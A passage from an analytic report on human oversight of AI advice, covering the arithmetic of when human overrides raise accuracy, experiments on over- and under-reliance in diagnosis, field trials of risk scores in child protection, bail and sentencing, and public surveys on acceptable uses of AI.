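If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, it gives nine correct answers for every wrong one. The person using it therefore improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Suppose she catches 60 of the errors but also overturns a tenth of the correct answers. She corrects 60 errors but introduces 90 new ones, so accuracy falls to 87 per cent.

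With a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time, the required ratio is 49. The tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If she again catches 60 per cent of them, she corrects 12, so she can wrongly overturn at most 11 of the 980 correct recommendations and still improve accuracy. If she still overturned a tenth of those, accuracy would fall to 89.4 per cent. A reviewer therefore has to be more discerning to improve on a better tool, and she has fewer errors to learn from.

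An official who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged, and one who overrides at random lowers it whenever the tool is right more than half the time. But an official who rarely intervenes, and does so because she has information the tool lacks, can meet even the stricter condition. The caller's allegation gave the Colorado teams this kind of information.

Participants in two recent studies fell short of the required ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, so to match the AI's accuracy they needed to reject wrong advice at three times the rate they rejected correct advice. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, which means they rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong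 advice, a ratio of only 1.4. With these overrides they were right 64 per cent of the time at best, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so the required ratio was about 3.3. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its wrong advice in 80 per cent of cases but adopted its correct advice in only 34 per cent. They mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of good judgement. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, the overall ratio was roughly 2.5 and accuracy was between 73 and 74 per cent.

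The errors can also be hard to catch. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles disagreements between the AI and the first person. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47 per cent of the time. Cases that mislead the AI often seem to mislead people too, which makes the second person's check less independent than it appears.

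The condition is stricter when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps only if the doctor then finds the right one. If she finds it half the time, the required ratio doubles. For a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, it rises from 9 to 18.

### Following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the formula, over-reliance corresponds to a low a and under-reliance to a high b. The used-car and ten-dataset studies found plenty of under-reliance, but in other experiments people followed advice they would have done better to ignore.

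*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

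The researchers made up the suggestions, and a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would be a poor one for a hospital to buy, so the experiment doesn't establish how often real radiologists are misled. It does show that trained people can give up a judgement they were capable of making, and automation bias is the obvious explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were with no advice.

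AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Those with access to AI advice almost never did, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they were not paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so they must have dropped some correct answers in favour of the AI's wrong ones. Paying for accuracy led people to override the AI more often, which suggests that they had been able to judge for themselves. In a sensitive decision, "I don't know" is often the most useful thing an official can say, because it is a reason to ask for another medical report or visit the family again.

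Showing people more about how the AI reached its answer doesn't necessarily help them spot errors. The tool in the used-car experiment assessed photographs and technical specifications separately before combining them. Mishra and colleagues arranged the cases so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more. Seeing them disagree didn't change participants' decisions.

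Written explanations did raise accuracy in the same experiment, in line with the larger gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found with explanations. But they did so mainly by making people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. That improves results when the advice is usually right and the person has been too stubborn, but it doesn't help the person whose case the AI gets wrong. (Remedies for over-reliance come later in the report.)

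### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Some of the best-known medical studies compare AI with doctors instead of testing doctors who use AI. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system with physicians who worked without it. The cases included 304 difficult ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergencies. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The physician or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if treatment would stay largely the same.

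EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system was right in 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. They worked alone, whereas a hospital would probably send such unusual cases to a team of specialists. The system's lead on the emergency cases was smaller but still large. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which an OpenAI model got 67 per cent of emergency cases right or nearly right and physicians 55 per cent.

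These results are strong evidence that an AI can diagnose written cases better than the doctor who might review its work. They can't show augmentation or synergy, because no doctor used the system. They also don't cover what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with physicians' own.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons. They randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases with or without AI. Those with AI gave their own answer first, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, and could revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

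*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American physicians with a customised version of the older GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to use the AI from the start or to answer alone before consulting it. Graders marked the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps on a 19-point scale. The score for physicians without AI comes from the second group's initial answers.

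| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, difficult cases | 36% with references | not tested | 83% |
| Microsoft AI, emergency cases | 47% | not tested | 80% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Doctors improved with AI in both trials, but did not beat the AI alone in either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone was too small to rule out chance. The rise from 75 to 82 per cent compares the same doctors before and after they consulted the AI, so some of it may come from a second look at the case.

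The doctors in the kidney trial tended to rely too little on the AI. They were wrong at first in 178 answers where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected only 85 of these. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the mammogram experiment. The kidney doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, which may have made them harder to mislead and harder to help. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

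Bentegeac and colleagues found that kidney doctors who were about to see AI suggestions gave correct first answers 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors without AI. The researchers do not explain the gap. It could be chance, or doctors may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. If they did, asking for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion might slightly weaken the independent judgement it is meant to preserve.

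Results vary in other trials too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 65 per cent of consultations without AI and 75 per cent with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians that found almost no benefit. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Access to a good model is not enough if doctors don't recognise when it is right.

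### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these figures depend on someone deciding what the correct answer is. In the journal cases, it was the published diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a predetermined answer, and physicians graded the rest by their own judgement. Their scores agreed very closely, which is reassuring, but doctors largely share an idea of what makes a good diagnosis. Such agreement is less likely when people are judging decisions about families, because they disagree about how far the state should intrude.

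Some parts of a sensitive decision have a right answer. The woman claiming the disability benefit either can or can't walk 50 metres on most days, and a study could test whether officials judge this better with a tool. It is harder to tell whether a Colorado team was right not to visit a family. If the child is fine, that doesn't prove the team was right, and a visit that finds nothing may still have been reasonable. Until someone decides what counts as an error in such cases, p, a and b have no values.

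The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the mistakes a reviewer corrects are on average three times as serious as the ones she introduces, perhaps because she finds children in danger but also orders some needless visits. With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, her overrides would then do more good than harm at any ratio above 3, instead of 9. At a ratio between 3 and 9, she would make the decisions less accurate but better overall. But the figure of three is a moral judgement, which can't be derived from accuracy scores. Field trials of risk scores can at least measure what later happens to people.

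## What happened when child-protection workers and judges were given risk scores?

The Colorado child-protection trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The trial randomly assigned each household, when it first appeared in a report, to have its children's risk scores shown to the team or hidden. The household kept that status if anyone reported it again. Someone looked up the report in the tool for both groups, but the screen showed no score for families in the control group. Using the scores was voluntary, but the teams recorded them in most cases.

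Grimon and Mills checked whether the children were better off by matching them to statewide hospital records. The agency's own records would have been a poor measure because they partly reflect what the agency chooses to do. The researchers had chosen in advance six kinds of hospital visit that earlier work links to abuse or neglect. These include visits for injuries, deliberate harm, exposure to drugs, and emergencies that proper care might have prevented. Any of these can happen in a good home, so the measure works only for comparing large groups. The researchers counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

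### Fewer injuries with the same number of visits

Children in the control group had an average of 0.166 hospital admissions for injury. With scores available, the average was 0.034 lower, a fall of 21 per cent (29 per cent in an earlier version of the paper). If the scores had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance of 5 in 100. Based on the paper's standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent.

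All six measures moved in the right direction. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046), although Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the measures. They also found that access to the score cut a child's chance of ending up in the worst 1 per cent on the index by 60 per cent, but they hadn't planned that comparison either. The score probably did help children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even a small benefit might justify the tool financially. It cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills use an estimate that each maltreated child costs the public at least $62,500, so preventing five cases would cover it.

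The teams achieved this without investigating more families, or even more of the children with high scores. In both groups, a child with a score of 18 was about as likely to get a visit as a child with a score of 4. One reason is that the caller's allegation, and what the law requires in response to it, often determine whether the agency investigates. Another is that the agency already knew many of the high-scoring families, and had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score within the previous year.

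Seeing the scores changed which children the teams chose to visit among children with the same score. Among children the teams decided not to visit, those in the group with scores later did better on the hospital index, though this result is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. No investigator had gone to these homes, so the difference must come from the teams' choices about whom to visit. When investigators did visit, they found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries simply by looking harder.

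### How a score could help without being followed

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. They looked for signs of this in notes from team discussions. With the score available, teams were 7 per cent more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5 per cent more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits also came almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

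The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The notes varied a lot in quality, and the changes in wording were small. A statistical model that used the notes' topics to guess whether a team had seen a score did only slightly better than chance (0.55 versus 0.5). Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, reminded workers to think about the family's past. If so, a much simpler prompt might do some of the same good.

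More direct evidence comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score didn't match their own view, they explained the mismatch away by saying that the tool relied too heavily on history and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score.

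Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The workers' criticisms were largely accurate, since these models rely on past records, so algorithm aversion can't explain all of their objections. But a worker who can always find a reason to dismiss a score she disagrees with will never learn from it that she was mistaken. The researchers argue that dismissing scores this way limits how much any such tool can achieve.

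If the workers in the trial behaved in the same way, two changed decisions are hard to reconcile with a 21 per cent fall in injuries. The score may mostly influence what a team talks about before anyone has taken a position. Although a transcript shows when a team reverses itself, it can't show what the team would have discussed without the score. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool arrived, when workers were still getting used to it.

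### Would the score have done better alone?

To estimate how the score would have done without the teams, Grimon and Mills took the children in the control group, ranked them by score, and imagined sending investigators to the top 30 per cent, the same share that the teams visited. They then worked out each child's outcome according to whether the team and the score would have agreed:

| | Score would select the child | Score would not select the child |
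|---|---|---|
| Team visited | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| Team did not visit | Improve the actual outcome by an assumed benefit of a visit | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because some of those children presumably benefited from their visit. Nobody knows how much a visit would have helped the children in the bottom left cell, so the researchers tried a range of values.

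Even on these generous terms, the score alone did no better than the teams that had access to it, unless a visit had an implausibly large benefit. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. That would be synergy, which does not appear on average in pooled laboratory experiments. But the teams' advantage over the score alone was within the margin of error, so the trial is only suggestive evidence of synergy, though it is direct evidence of augmentation.

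A second calculation is more useful to an agency because it tests a rule the agency could adopt: requiring a visit to every child with the top score of 20. Without the tool, the children with that score whom teams left unvisited later fared almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the hospital index. Required visits might have identified many of them. With the tool, the unvisited children with that score fared only 0.1 standard deviations worse than average. The teams had apparently already found most of the children in danger, so the rule would have added visits for little gain.

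### Why scores changed decisions differently elsewhere

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes another randomised trial, with a different result. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

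A high score led to more intervention in Northampton but not in Colorado. One likely reason is that people saw the score at different stages. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to look into a report at all, while the Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny and could respond to a high score directly by arranging services or a placement. It may also matter that the Colorado workers had to decide unanimously, since in a group of five, somebody will usually think of a reason why the score doesn't fit the case. Neither trial tested these explanations.

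The two trials also measured success differently. The fall in reports may partly result from the placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that was reported. Reports are an unreliable measure of harm in any case. In Colorado, the hospital measures improved while the number of new reports hardly changed. Removing a child is a grave step for a family, so more placements are an improvement only if those children needed them, and a drop in later reports can't establish that.

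A third pattern comes from a large county in the western United States, where a technical fault meant that the score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this fault to compare about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive track. They treated higher-risk reports no differently.

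These effects were small and faded over time. In the Colorado trial, too, there was no benefit among the last quarter of children to enter the sample. Grimon and Mills think this is because they could follow those children only briefly. That is reasonable, but a 17-month trial can't rule out that workers gradually start to ignore the scores.

### Who gets investigated

Oregon withdrew its screening tool amid concerns about built-in bias. In the control group of the Colorado trial, Black children with below-average scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the gap nearly disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills state in their abstract that the tool reduced surveillance of Black children, which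 is a strong conclusion to draw from such small numbers.

The results on children's health are weaker still. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged groups and other children shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result that came from a software error. Grimon and Mills argue that the data still make it unlikely that the tool widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but they don't claim this for race.

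Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a better place to study race because about half of its reports involve a Black child. It has used a similar score, from the same group of developers, since August 2016. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what workers there decided with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child with a score of 15 or more:

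| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The county's gap narrowed from 11.3 to 9 points, and other changes in law and practice around that time may have contributed. The often-quoted fall from 20 to 9 points compares the actual gap with an estimate of what it would have been if the score alone had decided, which the county never allowed. The comparison shows that full automation would probably have made the gap much wider, and this held at every cut-off the researchers tried.

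Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021 to find out why they disagreed with the score. Many thought it was too high for families who had used a lot of public services, since those families leave more records, and too low for families who could pay for private therapists. One worker wanted to close a case with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which made a home visit pointless. Some workers also considered that callers may report Black families too readily.

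This account of how workers narrowed the gap has a weakness. Until December 2017, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores in some cases, but the researchers used corrected scores in their analysis. So some of the apparent disagreement was with scores the workers never saw.

The score alone would have been slightly more accurate than the workers, at 51.0 per cent against 46.5. Accuracy here means correctly predicting whether somebody would report the child again within two months or the agency would remove the child within two years. The workers said they wanted to know whether the child was safe now, and were not trying to predict either outcome. They also pointed out that some new reports come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether the score or the workers were better at protecting children.

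*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), a newer study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, is more favourable to the tool. They followed nearly 80,000 Allegheny reports from 2010 to 2019, mostly about neglect, and estimate that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. For removals, they also compared these reports with allegations of abuse, which the score could not affect because the county must always investigate them. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool, so she has a stake in the findings, but the method is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

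The county's rules may explain how a score with a wide racial gap of its own could narrow the gap in people's decisions. For the highest scores, the screen shows a notice instead of a number, and an investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor approves an exception. Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the effect among these reports. If nearly every family in this group gets a visit, Black and white families in it are treated more alike, whatever the proportions of each. This default also puts more pressure on workers than the Colorado score did, though in the early years supervisors still closed about a fifth of the cases that the tool had marked for investigation.

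### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

Judges have received risk scores for years, but randomised trials of their effect are rare. One took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge sees people shortly after their arrest and either releases them on a promise to return to court or requires cash bail, a deposit of money. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, be arrested again or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the scores and recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

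Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), used 1,891 of these cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone. They count two kinds of error. A missed arrest happens when the judge releases someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime. A needless bail happens when the judge requires money from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The overall loss from a way of deciding is:

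loss = share of missed arrests + w × share of needless bails

Here w is how bad a needless bail is compared with a missed arrest. If w is 1, the loss is the error rate.

Nobody can observe a needless bail, because once the judge has required money, we can't know what the person would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment. Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble was either correctly released or needlessly bailed, and the total number of such people should be the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases 55 people in every 100 without the recommendation and 58 with it, needless bails must have fallen by 3 in every 100, even though nobody can say which people were spared.

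Comparing the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations alone is harder, because no defendants had their bail set by formula. Where the two agree, their results are the same. Where the formula recommends bail but the judge released the person, the person's later record shows whether bail would have been unnecessary. Where the formula recommends release but the judge required bail, the researchers calculate the result under the most and least favourable assumptions about what the person would have done if released. The true result lies between the two, and the range is narrower when the judge and the formula agree more often. Unlike the Colorado calculation, this one does not require a guess about how much an intervention helps.

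When the judge was shown the recommendation, their decisions matched it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but there was no significant difference in either kind of error. The judge still departed from it in roughly 30 per cent of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher.

The formula alone would have produced many more needless bails than the judge did, with no clear reduction in missed arrests. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on w, how many times as bad a needless bail is as a missed arrest. The judge was clearly better when w was at least 1.78. Below that, the data don't show which was better, and the formula was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. The researchers got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, an older language model, to make the decisions from the same information.

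The trial tested only one judge, so its findings may reflect that judge more than judges in general. The analysis covers only about 40 per cent of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result. Their definition of a correct decision is also debatable. It counts cash bail as correct for a man who would commit a new crime whether or not he had to pay, although bail achieves nothing in that case.

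### Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia, software scores people convicted of certain crimes and recommends an alternative to jail, such as probation, for those at low risk of reoffending. Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher at Tulane, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. They also reduced the gap between men's and women's sentences.

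When risk-scoring software recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected the advice more often for Black defendants. Compared with similar white defendants, Black defendants received alternatives 6 per cent less often and jail terms that averaged a month longer. Ho attributes this to unconscious bias. Judges see things in court that the software has no record of, but this would explain the gap only if damaging facts were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same low score.

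Ho also concludes that following the advice reduces crime. About 14 per cent of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation of leniency, compared with about 26 per cent when the judge jailed them despite it. This comparison is much less convincing, because the judges chose whom to jail and may have picked people who were more likely to reoffend. The higher figure could then reflect good judgement about risk just as easily as the damage done by jail.

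Letting people override a score doesn't by itself make decisions fairer or less fair. Overrides widened a racial gap in Virginia, but in Allegheny County they left a smaller gap than the score alone would have produced. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier study of bail in which judges' departures from a tool also left Black defendants worse off. The difference may lie in which advice people rejected. The Allegheny workers often dismissed high scores that they attributed to a family's long public record, which Black families are more likely to have, while the Virginia judges rejected advice to be lenient.

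### The people who were scored

Trials like these can measure what happens to people after a decision, which laboratory experiments can't do. They can also show whether staff will use a tool, as the Colorado teams did. None of these trials measured whether families or defendants found the process acceptable.

The design of the Wisconsin trial made it hard to ask defendants for their views. The method works only if defendants don't know whether the judge has seen a recommendation, because that knowledge could change how they behave after release. In Colorado, even a family under investigation was unlikely to hear about the score, since the investigator normally didn't know it either. A fall in injuries is a strong reason for a parent to accept such a tool, but some parents might still object to a prediction based on their past, or to learning about it only afterwards. Researchers could interview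 families after a trial without affecting its results, but they would first have to tell them that there had been a score.

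## Which uses of AI do people find morally acceptable?

The trials of risk scores left out the views of families and defendants, but other researchers have asked the wider public about such uses of AI. Most respondents judged a one-line description of a tool rather than a tool that had affected them.

### A hundred uses on one scale

The widest set of ratings comes from a survey of 589 Americans by Eriksson and colleagues. They described 100 ways to use or treat AI, half personal and half organisational. Each participant saw 12 descriptions, drawn at random from one half. Participants first reported their experience of each use. They then marked whether they thought it was risky, dishonest or unnatural, benefited someone, or reduced accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

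The averages ran from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. This table shows some sensitive uses, with the share of participants who ticked each quality:

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
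| Decisions on asylum and immigration | 2.42 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Diagnosing mental health conditions | 3.10 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Emergency triage in hospitals | 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
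| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

None of these uses scored above neutral, whereas detecting financial fraud scored 5.60. The wording probably affected the scores a good deal. Crime prediction may have scored highest of these uses because it was described as AI that predicts and prevents crimes "before they occur", which implies that it works. The researchers also asked only how "acceptable" each use was, without mentioning morality. The low score for pilotless passenger planes (1.94) may reflect a fear of crashing more than a moral objection.

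The sentencing description ruled out human review, while the one for triage didn't mention it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests how much human review matters. In a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on parole without human supervision, but 26 per cent would let it assist. The survey also asked about hiring, loans, college admission and priority for a medical procedure, and for each of the five decisions, between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI at all. Keeping a person in charge makes AI acceptable to more people, but about half the public would apparently object even to a tool that only advises.

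### Predicting the ratings from five qualities

Eriksson and colleagues then tested whether the five qualities could predict how acceptable a use would be. For the 40 organisational uses that involve doing something with AI (and not to it), the best-fitting formula was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

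Each quality is the share of participants who ticked it, from 0 to 1, and the number in front of it is how much the predicted rating would change if that share rose from 0 to 1. For emergency triage, the sum is 5.92 − 1.12 + 0.41 − 0.25 − 1.00 − 0.46, or about 3.5, compared with an actual rating of 3.75. For sentencing, the formula predicts 1.83, and the actual rating was 1.85. It is less accurate for benefits eligibility, where it predicts 4.06 and the actual rating was 3.59.

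The predicted ratings for triage and sentencing differ by 1.7 points. Risk and benefit together account for about 0.6 points of that difference, and dishonesty alone for another 0.6. Participants didn't have to explain their answers, and it isn't obvious why 39 per cent of them thought it dishonest to let AI set criminal sentences.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how far better performance could raise acceptance. If a sentencing tool worked so well that nobody thought it risky and everybody saw a benefit, and the other three qualities stayed the same, its predicted rating would be 4.2, barely above neutral. Triage would reach 5.3 under the same assumptions. These predictions go well beyond the data, because the formula describes differences between uses, not what happens when one use improves. People who learned that a tool was excellent might also stop finding it unnatural. The participants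 saw no performance figures, so their ratings of risk and benefit reflect impressions.

For personal uses, perceived benefit had the largest effect of the five qualities (2.72), but for organisational uses its effect was not statistically significant. People may still care about the benefits of organisational uses. Across all 100 uses, those that seemed beneficial tended not to seem unnatural, and with only 40 organisational uses it is hard to separate the two effects.

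### How much the five qualities explain

To test the approach on all 100 uses, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 of them, predicted the average acceptability of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. The five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent. People's views of a use's risks and benefits therefore predict much of its acceptability, but the other three qualities improve the prediction substantially.

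These percentages are high partly because they concern averages. About 70 people rated each use. One may have given triage a 2 because she dislikes computers, and another a 6 because he once waited all night in an emergency department. Averaging cancels out most of these personal differences, so the formula doesn't need to predict them. Only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from which use the person was rating, so even a formula that predicted every average perfectly could explain no more than that. This formula would explain about a third of the variation. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a score of 4.00 for crime prediction could mean that most people are neutral or that they are split between strong approval and strong disapproval.

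Another difficulty is that the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability, so somebody who dislikes a use may call it risky for that reason. In their strictest check, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, worked out the share of each group who ticked a quality, and averaged the two shares with equal weight. This kept a use from looking risky merely because it had more critics. The five qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation.

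That check probably overcorrects. If people reject a use because they think it is risky, the difference between critics and supporters is part of what the formula should capture, and the check removes it. The five qualities' real contribution may well lie between 46.6 and 91.4 per cent. But the check used all five together, so it doesn't show how much dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability add to risk and benefit once this problem is dealt with. Critics and supporters largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on which were more beneficial (0.20). Experiments are needed to find out what causes the objections, and the next section covers them.

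### Reasons, and what would change people's minds

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 Americans whether developers should build particular AI systems, why, and what would change their answer. Each participant considered either five systems that would do professional jobs or five for personal health. Of those asked about each system, about 83 per cent favoured developing an AI for IT support, 67 per cent one that gives medical advice, 52 per cent an AI lawyer, and 38 per cent an AI primary school teacher.

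The researchers used a language model to sort the written answers, after checking it against 100 answers that people had labelled. Some answers weighed costs and benefits, such as wider access to medical advice. Others appealed to a rule or to something valuable in itself, for example by saying that "human interaction is better". People who gave this second kind of reason were more likely to reject a system, but it appeared in only 30 per cent of answers about the teacher and 22 per cent of those about the lawyer, the two highest shares. Most people argued from consequences, at least in their written answers.

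When asked what would change their minds, people cited the system's performance (including bias and privacy as well as accuracy) in 53.3 per cent of answers, its effects on society in 42.3 per cent and how people use it in 31.8 per cent. For the professional roles, which included an interviewer who decides eligibility for government support, they cited social effects most often, in 50.6 per cent of answers, compared with 46.4 per cent for performance. Better performance would satisfy only some of these people. One participant would oppose an AI lawyer if it put lawyers out of work, and a more accurate one might put more of them out of work. Another would accept the eligibility interviewer if it were "only used to read and screen applications but not for making decisions".

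These answers are easy to overinterpret. Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind, but this is unsurprising because the survey asked everyone to name a condition that would. The percentages are also rough because 100 people or fewer considered each system.

### Welfare, cancer and policing in Britain

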